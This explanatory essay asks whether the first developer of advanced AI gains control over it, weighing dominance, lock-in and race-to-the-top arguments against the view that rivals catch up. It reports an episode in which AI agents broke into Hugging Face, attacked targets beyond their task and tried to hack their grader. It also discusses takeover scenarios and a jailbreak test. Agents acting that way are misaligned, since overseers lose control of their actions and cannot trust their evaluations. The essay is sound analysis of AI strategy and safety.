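# Does moving first give control over how advanced AI turns out?

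## What it means to move first, and what it means to control the outcome

Companies and governments that race to build advanced artificial intelligence often defend the race by predicting that whoever builds powerful AI first will decide how it turns out. A developer that believes this and distrusts its rivals may see hurrying as the responsible choice, even if it thinks hurrying is dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two analysts at the American research organisation RAND, trace the all-out race to governments' expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

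Versions of the prediction differ in what the winner has to do. In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued for keeping the United States ahead of China. According to its *2028* (2026), the political systems in which developers create the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and those rules will help determine whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, which makes size the deciding factor rather than timing. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) contains a more modest version. It describes the company's work as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. That bet requires Anthropic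 to be among the leaders but not to be first. The prediction has also been used as a slogan. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

### First, ahead, and ahead when it matters

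A first mover, or pioneer, is the first actor to build, sell or field a new kind of technology. A follower enters later, often by copying the pioneer's work or improving on it. These definitions can be hard to apply. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, by the business scholars Lieberman and Montgomery, opens with the question "first mover in what?" One firm may develop a technology, another may sell the first product, and a third may build up the market. The answer also depends on how widely one draws the market. Other researchers classed Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery class it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. In industries that advance by generations, such as memory chips, each generation has its own first mover. AI models also come in generations, so a company can be first to one level of capability and a follower at the next.

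Being first depends only on dates, so later events can't change it. Docutel made the first automatic teller machines, but it no longer shaped the market once banks wanted computer systems that could transfer funds electronically.

A lead is how far the front-runner is currently ahead of its closest rival. Writers on AI usually give it in months. Anthropic estimated the American lead over China in May 2026 to be "at least several months".

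Being ahead when it matters means holding the lead when the technology brings power or money. CBS had a colour television system before RCA brought out its own, but black-and-white sets could not receive the CBS colour broadcasts. Colour television took off only after RCA introduced a compatible system, so RCA was ahead when the public was ready to buy.

People disagree about when that moment will come for AI. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armies by about 2028. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. In one of its two scenarios for that year, the democracies have developed the technology first but have no security advantage from it, because China has put nearly equal systems to use faster. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the moment may be ten or more years away. He argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma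 on US-China AI Competition* from diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who had it first to others, and into actual use. Ding studied more than ten technologies of similarly broad use and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. Ding wrote before the summer of 2026, and since then AI's growing ability to help build its successors has sharply sped up progress. That weakens any forecast of slow growth in capabilities, but it weakens his main point less, because that point is about how long armies and businesses take to reorganise around a tool they already have.

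As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable public AI models. They are the leading frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models of their time), and they hold stronger models that they have not released. The main followers are Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are some months behind. Chinese developers also make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

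### Four things that "control" can mean

"Deciding how AI turns out" could refer to at least four different achievements.

Controlling the outcome can mean keeping or widening the lead. Writers on AI strategy call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

Another is setting rules that others follow. Governments do this through law and technical standards. In *America's AI Action Plan*, for example, the administration aims to spread American systems, hardware and standards worldwide. Companies do it by example. Several frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that such practices will start a race to the top, in which a leading developer's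 safety practices push its rivals to match them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic set out to get AI companies to compete on safety.

Control can also mean setting technical designs that last. An early choice about how to build a system may persist long after better choices exist, and even after whoever made it has lost the lead. Economists call this lock-in when changing the choice has become too costly or impossible.

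Finally, a developer may or may not control its own AI, meaning that the AI does what the developer intends and stops when told to.

An actor can have a technical lead, influence over other developers, or control of its own AI systems without having the others. A developer whose best model is a year ahead of every rival's could keep that lead while competitors ignore its safety framework, engineers elsewhere drop its design for a better one, and its own AI agents do things nobody asked for. A university group could publish a design that the whole industry adopts without ever training a leading model, and a small firm could keep perfect control of a weak system without affecting anyone else's.

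Being ahead in AI has not always given developers control over their own systems. In July 2026 a swarm of agents belonging to OpenAI, a frontier developer, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, Amodei writes, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei, who runs the competitor Anthropic, does not treat the episode as one company's failure and says that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. He now argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A developer that slows down alone gains more control over its own systems but gives up part of its lead and the control that comes with it. This is part of why Amodei wants governments and other developers to join in.

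These meanings are easy to confuse. In its argument about China, Anthropic moves from where developers build the best systems, to who writes the rules, to whether the technology is safe. Both steps are claims about cause and effect, and either could be false even if the other is true.

### What preserves a lead

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the standard business-school advice on launching a product was to be first. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery argued over the evidence in 1986 and then published a review of the existing research, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. The review, *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), identified three mechanisms that favour the pioneer and four that favour later entrants. Ten years later, they added network effects to the pioneer's side. They have since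 advised readers to be suspicious of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't name a plausible mechanism for the case at hand, which is good advice for AI as well.

The advantage they had in mind was a firm's profit, market share or survival, so their mechanisms mainly explain how an actor stays ahead. Some can also spread a pioneer's standards or keep its designs in use, but none makes the pioneer better at governing what it has built.

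Learning comes first on their list. A firm's costs fall and its products improve with experience, and the firm that started earliest has the most experience. Patents and secrecy can keep the knowledge inside the firm, but a study by Levin and colleagues, which Lieberman and Montgomery cite, found that patents matter in relatively few industries, while learning and lead time matter in many. In AI this mechanism could take the form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, giving the developer with the best model an advantage in building the next one.

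A pioneer can also seize scarce assets before anyone else wants them. In ordinary markets these include raw materials, good locations and a place in customers' minds. In AI the scarce asset is advanced chips. Anthropic describes the contest with China as largely a race for computing power. It cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia.

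Buyers also face costs when they switch suppliers. They train their staff on a product, buy software that works with it and sign contracts that penalise leaving. Airlines created frequent-flyer schemes to make switching more costly. A later entrant has to offer enough to make up for these costs. A business that has built its software and working routines around one developer's AI model would have to rebuild and retest them to move to another.

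Network effects arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The largest user base attracts more users, along with firms that make compatible products. In AI, programmers write tools for the models that most people use, and this is the most likely meaning of the White House's claim about the largest ecosystem. The pioneer gets only the first chance at such an effect. CBS had that chance in colour television, but the millions of black-and-white sets that were incompatible with its system held it back.

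### What helps followers

Followers can free-ride on the pioneer, which pays to educate buyers and find out what works. They learn from published research, from staff who change jobs and by taking the product apart. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs, and that they had duplicated 60% of them within four years. AI developers can copy unusually directly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, and also calls this free-riding.

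Followers can wait until there is less uncertainty. Early entrants in a new industry try many designs, and most fail. A follower that enters once a dominant design has emerged avoids paying for those failures. In AI, a follower can see which training methods succeed before paying for a large training run of its own.

A shift in technology or demand can make the pioneer's strengths worthless. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer with great success but failed when personal computers arrived. The new technology often develops while the old one is still growing, so the pioneer has trouble seeing the threat. For an AI developer, a new training method might need far fewer chips, or customers might come to prefer a cheap model they can run on their own machines.

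Pioneers also suffer from inertia. They have already spent money on equipment suited to the old product, they hesitate to launch a new one that would take sales from it, and their organisations become slow to change. A developer that makes its money by selling access to a closed model has a similar reason not to release a cheap open-weight model, even when a rival is about to.

Lieberman and Montgomery judge that the advantages of following are often stronger than those of moving first. They add that rivals can most easily overtake a pioneer where products improve quickly and buyers agree on which product is best. AI models improve very quickly, and buyers mostly prefer the more capable one, though some care more about price. These conditions alone suggest that leads in AI would be short.

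Feedback could reverse that expectation. Better AI may attract more users, who may bring in money and experience that the developer may use to improve its AI further. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models a contest of this kind between two economies. The title refers to a state of competition in which the leader's economic lead keeps widening and the follower can no longer close it. In some of the simulations the follower catches up, and in others a modest early lead grows into dominance, even without recursive self-improvement.

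## The case that the leader gains control, by dominance or by example

Some people expect the leading AI developer to control how advanced AI turns out by becoming so powerful that nobody can resist it. Others expect rivals and lawmakers to follow the leader's example, which takes influence but not supremacy. An organisation can hope for both. Anthropic, for example, wants the United States to pull far ahead of China and wants other AI companies to copy its safeguards.

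### How a lead could turn into dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the dominance argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarizes the relevant chapter's question as whether a single AI project will get to "dictate the future". Bostrom thinks one might if it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and he describes how that could happen.

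The process starts with recursive self-improvement. Bostrom writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply nearly all the effort. As the system improves, it supplies more, and after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it supplies most. From then on, every improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. If recalcitrance stays the same, the system's intelligence grows exponentially, possibly with a very short doubling time.

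Bostrom doesn't claim to know how the difficulty will change. He thought it might drop suddenly once a system could read well enough to take in whole libraries within weeks. Developers now train their models on much of the internet from the start, so they have already made that gain, but the feedback loop doesn't depend on it.

Next, the gap between the leader and its rivals widens. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from roughly human-level AI to the crossover, and three more to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A rival that starts six months later is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a hill, where the distance between them grows once the one in front passes the top and speeds up downhill.

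A lead of fixed length gives the leader a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

Bostrom accepts that copying helps followers, but he thinks a follower can fall so far behind that it no longer understands what it is copying. He also thinks a leader far enough ahead could stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. In the six technology races he looked at between the Cold War superpowers, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, the first project would probably complete that transition before the second had begun it.

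The leader then has to turn better AI into power over other people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from experts who expect this to happen. They imagine new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Some add automated factories that could produce all of this in enormous quantities.

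Finally, the leader uses its power to stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls the result a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency sits at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI.

A leader with the power to do this may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom explains this partly by the fact that, even with a monopoly, conquering the world by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably destructive. A leader with a large enough technological advantage might be able to disarm everyone without killing anybody, which would be much more tempting. He adds that a single AI, unlike a group of human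 conspirators, does not have to worry about betrayal from within.

Amadori and colleagues note that people who expect dominance also assume the developer will be able to control its superintelligence. If it can't, the same four steps end with the AI in charge and the developer among the losers. The argument about speed doesn't show that the developer will keep control.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to states in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. He thinks a lead of only months could be enough if AI improves explosively. In his view, nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

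Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States would use this position to bargain. Once its victory was certain, it would offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits and freedom from American interference if they accepted limits on AI and common safety rules. He does not take that victory for granted, and expects China to be a formidable competitor. The plan is risky because the losing side has to realise that it has lost before it will accept the offer, and a government that realises this may prefer to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger and wants the United States to make the offer early enough to avoid last-ditch sabotage.

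### Outgrowing everyone else

Dominance might not require force. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow until it made up almost the whole world economy.

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two countries grow by the same percentage every year, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots. More output would buy more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would keep rising. (He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.) In his simplest model, a country's output at time *t* is

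Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant that is the same for every country. In this model a country's growth rate is always k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two countries, one starting at twice the size of the other. The formula sends the larger country's output to infinity at a certain date. Halfway to that date the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one, and nine-tenths of the way there it is eleven times the size. Real economies can't become infinite, so the model stops applying at some point, but by then the leader could be far ahead.

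Trade makes it harder for a leader to pull ahead, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, and the larger bloc outgrows the smaller one. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if everyone got AGI at the same time, the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading partners. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

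No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson doesn't think this would protect the countries that fall behind. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries, and cutting off trade overnight might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But a country on course for dominance could cut its trade with the others gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got better terms. If its economy doubled every year, it would soon make up the lost output.

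He takes diffusion much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI might strengthen this effect. American AI companies will have vast amounts of intellectual labour to sell, while most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. To profit from their AI, these companies will sell its services to manufacturers in Germany, for example, and the AI will teach them to build better robots there. The next generation of robots will then start out in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies badly want to make.

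Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips and outgrows authoritarian countries. This is a much weaker claim than that moving first gives control, because being ahead only gives the leader an opportunity, and it has to give up a lot of trade to take it.

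A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* suggested that leaks might almost stop once AI does the research. No human employee would know the secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or hire away, and the commenter thought it would be easy to stop the AIs from leaking. The point about employees is good, but the one about AIs assumes that developers will control their agents better than OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

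A country might make a temporary economic lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep that advantage even after everyone else caught up in technology. Davidson is unsure whether such a country could claim a larger share of this energy than it has of the world economy, since others would see what was happening and claim their own.

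Davidson also considers whether one company could do all this. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else put together. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, possibly before a competitor matched its AI. Davidson originally thought this probably wouldn't happen, because he expected that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. He has since said it looks more plausible if the company has already been through an explosion in AI software.

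### Does dominance need a sudden leap?

Bostrom's case is most plausible if AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming within weeks, and many people who expect slower progress reject his conclusion. In a reply that Grace published with her chapter guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them, because the group does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. The figure falls as the budget grows, so a developer spending $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive. Leading developers now spend far more than Christiano's hypothetical team.

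In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's picture of gradual progress but argues that dominance is still possible. Since the Industrial Revolution began, he argues, the strongest country has several times been able to defeat the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. Nobody conquered the world this way because nobody was ever thirty years ahead. But Christiano expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. At that rate, a lead of between four months and three years would give as large an advantage as thirty years used to.

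A project could get such a lead by using all the public research while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would then know more than any single rival, even if all its rivals together were innovating faster. Kokotajlo thought a well-funded company could keep this up for years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage this way at 30% or more, even if progress was gradual.

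One objection is that the other projects could join forces and share their discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that sharing research is harder to organise than a trade embargo, because much of it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. His second point preserves the prediction that somebody ends up dominant, but not the claim that it would be the first mover, since the coalition would consist of followers.

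Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals will discover those 300 ideas in less than four months, and the leader will need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

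The leader can build up that many if it makes most of its own progress. But if nine-tenths of its new ideas come from public research, everyone speeds up together and its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

Even with this correction, he still thinks that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. But the correction shows that acceleration alone won't ensure that the leader wins. A lot depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own and how much of that it can keep secret.

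### Why the control could last

Earlier dominant empires all fell, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could remove the usual causes of collapse and so let a dominant institution pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

They begin with what brought down governments in the past. Foreign armies defeated some, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years. Leaders aged and died, and their successors had different goals. New inventions spread new values, as the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Soldiers and police sometimes joined a rebellion or refused to put it down.

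An institution run by AI might avoid each of these. AI systems don't grow old. A government whose army and police were loyal machines would not need human supporters who might change sides. If it dominated the whole world, no foreign army would be left to invade it, and it could watch everyone closely enough to stop a rival from gaining strength.

An institution with AGI could also make its goals outlast the people who chose them. It could store an entire artificial mind that understood its founders' wishes in detail, and ask it about new problems. With only a written constitution, later generations have to guess what the founders would have said. Engineers can protect stored data from small errors by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ, and from disasters by keeping the copies far apart.

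It is harder to stop an AI's goals from changing as it learns. Whenever the institution faced an important decision, it could restart the original version, brief several copies in different ways, and let them discuss the answer. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophical and technical work that might lead its AI systems to reconsider their goals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident about preserving the information and fighting off threats than about keeping the AI's goals fixed. They say they are arguing about what is feasible, and they spend little time on how likely anyone is to do it. Some of what people lock in could be good, such as basic rights or a ban on certain weapons.

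Two of their conditions matter most for the question of moving first. Someone has to work out how to get AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, which nobody has done. The institution also needs overwhelming power from the start, which in their main scenario comes from an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers. The lock-in argument therefore explains how control might last once somebody has it, but doesn't show that the first developer will be the one who gets it. A broad agreement among states could produce the same permanence without any of them winning a race.

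### Leading by example

A developer that hopes for a race to the top needs much less power. It wants to show other companies that a safeguard is practical and give them reasons to adopt it. Anthropic (2026) explained this reasoning when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it introduced in September 2023.

The framework began as a set of if-then promises. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Anthropic hoped the promises would force its own staff to take safeguards seriously, and that other companies would publish similar policies. These might then become an industry standard or a model for laws.

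If a leading developer adds a filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons and its products still sell, competitors can no longer say that such a filter would cost too much or annoy too many customers. Anthropic built such filters, programs that check what users type and what the model answers, and found that it could run them without unreasonable costs.

The competitor still needs a reason to copy the filter. Business customers might prefer a supplier that is less likely to embarrass them, and researchers who worry about the dangers might choose to work for a more careful employer, so a competitor that does nothing could lose both. Lawmakers can then require every company to adopt the practice. This is easier if a successful company already does it, because lawmakers can copy its policy and don't have to guess whether it is practical.

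This is why Anthropic's bet depends on being near the frontier. A small company with weak models could adopt the same filter, but its rivals could reasonably say that they could learn little from its experience about running the most capable systems. A developer at the frontier also sees evidence of danger early. Anthropic hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act as well.

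The theory works best for safeguards that a company can manage on its own, and Anthropic acknowledges this. The strongest protection against theft of its models, for example, would have to withstand the most capable state hackers, and the company cites a RAND report that calls that level of security "currently not possible". From the beginning, Anthropic expected to need governments' help with the most demanding measures. An example also can't do much for a safeguard that would make the leader lose its lead, because rivals who saw it fall behind would learn not to copy it. The record since 2023 is where to check whether companies followed Anthropic's framework and kept their promises when that became hard.

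### A lead that buys time

Anthropic's *2028* essay draws on both views. It argues that the United States and its allies should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that they can secure it if they act quickly. It does not call for a singleton and predicts that competition will continue, but it also predicts that the lead will grow.

According to Anthropic, an advantage in chips turns into an advantage in methods and then in models, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so finds more ways to improve its software. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen this effect. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, American developers would have access to about eleven times as much computing power as China's whole AI sector.

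Anthropic then imagines two scenarios for 2028. In one, the American government has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American AI is one to two years ahead, and democracies use that time to write the rules for AI. Their lead attracts allies, who buy American AI and support American standards, and this strengthens the lead. In the other, the government takes neither step, and Chinese models are only months behind and cheap enough to win customers in much of the world.

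Anthropic also expects a large lead to make AI safer. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic says that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers published any safety test results in 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

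These figures support Anthropic's worry about Chinese models, but they count against its hopes for a race to the top. By 2025 the leading American developers had been setting an example for some time, and most of their Chinese rivals had not followed it. Anthropic argues that the United States could influence Chinese practice more effectively with a larger lead. That may be true, but the essay offers little evidence for it, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

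A lead over China would also not remove the pressure to hurry. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, a small number of American companies share the frontier. They would still be racing each other, and a company that paused for six months to test a model could lose its customers to an American competitor. A two-year national lead would give these companies time for caution only if they agreed to use it that way or the government made them.

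### What each view predicts

If the dominance view is right, followers should find it increasingly hard to catch up, mainly after AI has taken over much of AI research. Short leads in 2023 or 2024 therefore don't refute it. The test gets stronger as AI does more of the research. If AI does most of the research at several companies and they remain close together, that would be strong evidence against Bostrom's second step. A widening gap alone would not confirm his mechanism, since leads also grew without self-improvement in some of RAND's simulations.

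Amadori and colleagues quote an old Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. The models of 2027 and 2028 will show whether the prediction was right.

Measuring a lead only in months could be misleading. A six-month lead may mean a small difference in capability one year and a huge one in another, as Bostrom's cyclists illustrate. A fair test has to measure what the leader can do that its rival can't, as well as how long the rival takes to catch up. It should also cover whether the leader gains any power from the difference. A developer could be far ahead on every benchmark and still be unable to stop a competitor from training its next model.

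The race to the top can work even if leads are short, provided that rivals watch the leader and customers or governments reward them for following. If it works, safeguards should spread from the companies that introduce them to their competitors. Measures that take little money or effort are weak evidence of this, since a company may publish a safety policy because it looks good or because a new law requires it. Stronger evidence would be a rival delaying a profitable model, or paying for expensive security, because the leader had done so first. If the leader introduces an expensive safeguard and then drops it because nobody followed, its rivals have set the standard.

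## The case that the leader does not gain control: rivals catch up, or racing undoes it

Sceptics doubt that racing gives a leader either the lasting advantage it needs to dominate or the time it needs to set a careful example. Some expect rivals to catch up before a lead is of much use. Others argue that hurrying provokes attacks, weakens safety work and may produce an AI that its builder can't control. Rivals are most likely to catch up if AI improves gradually, because knowledge then has time to spread, while hurrying does the most damage if AI improves explosively.

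### Knowledge leaks

Like Anthropic, the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. A country that falls behind in AI can keep building. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, frighten it into permanent obedience, or destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it indefinitely. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who want this should say so. Their criticism is fair against people who use "winning" as a slogan, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom or Aschenbrenner, who describe what the winner would do with its power.

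Arbel and Tokson's main argument is that rivals can copy the leader. A company that releases a new kind of product shows everyone else that it works, even if it doesn't explain how. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach was worth investing in and shifted their efforts to it. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too.

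Knowledge also reaches rivals in more ordinary ways. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distillation campaigns that it says involved more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Spies might steal what companies keep secret, since an AI model sits on a private company's networked computers and is easier to reach than a nuclear secret in a government vault.

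Some technologies have stayed with their first owners for decades. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Copying either takes enormous factories and skills that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. AI knowledge, by contrast, spreads through papers, public access to models, and researchers who change employers.

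The lithography example complicates the diffusion argument, though, because AI runs on those chips. A follower might know everything the leader knows and still be unable to run as many experiments. Arbel and Tokson answer that o1 shifted the contest from computing power towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could compete more easily. But o1 is only one case, and they accept that any lasting lead may come from chips, data centres and electricity.

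### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Even knowledge that stays secret does little for its owner until people use it, as Ding's example of electricity showed. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the weapons that matter, such as drones, and a country with a better model still has to manufacture them.

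The country that gains most from AI may not be the one that invents it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suggest that if AI spreads through economies as industrial technology did, other states could keep rough military parity by developing and adopting their own AI. They think a state could gain an advantage by spreading AGI through its economy, even if it didn't lead in developing the technology.

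In business, Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects that would keep customers with the first seller. Many users switch between models for price or convenience, and some value speed or reliability over the cleverest answer. Arbel and Tokson admit there are strong arguments on both sides.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for the argument that rivals catch up. In May 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expected each improvement to be harder than the last, with hardware and electricity eventually limiting everyone, so that followers would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. By October, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they thought the feedback loop had arguably begun, because AI agents had become crucial to AI engineering. As with Bostrom's cyclists, a follower that enters the loop closes the gap only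 if the leader's progress slows as the problems get harder, and nobody yet knows how soon that will happen.

### A lead worth having is worth attacking

Katzke and Futerman accept nearly all the premises of the argument for racing. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They then ask how a rival government would behave.

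A rival government that expects the leader to become invincible has a strong reason to act first. It could sabotage the leader's data centres, attack them over the internet or bomb them, and it might judge a limited war less dangerous than permanent subjection. It could also steal the leader's work, which would let it keep pace and erase the lead. Good security protects the lead from theft, but it makes war more likely because rivals who can't steal the work have more reason to attack. A project concentrated at one secure site is also easier to hit.

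Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a leader could avoid alarming its rival. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then there is no race. The leader might hide its progress, which is difficult when the work needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or the rival might think it could still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. A lead long enough to allow caution may therefore also be long enough to alarm the rival.

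The prediction of theft is better supported than the prediction of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would prevent theft by the best-equipped states. Observers generally put AI companies at the second or third level, and the companies can't close that gap in a few months. Katzke and Futerman base their prediction of war partly on a strategy game in which players who fell behind regularly attacked the leader, but those players didn't face the losses that a real war would bring.

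Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would strike. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is late, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country is an enormous risk. They still think a government might take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

### Haste and the loss of control

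Racing also limits what safety research can achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the most capable AI a developer could handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. Safety tests let the developer see when its AI is about to become more capable than it can safely handle. That knowledge is useful only to a developer willing and able to stop, so a racer gets much less from its forecasts, audits and tests for dangerous abilities.

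Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long before the next generation arrives. Lawmakers and diplomats have less time too, which makes it harder to write good laws and negotiate treaties.

Supporters of fast development reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that AI could soon do much of the safety research itself. If so, the number of months available for that research would matter less than how much AI labour a developer gives to it. But a race could reduce that amount too, because a developer that uses AI labour for safety may fall behind a competitor that uses it to build a better model.

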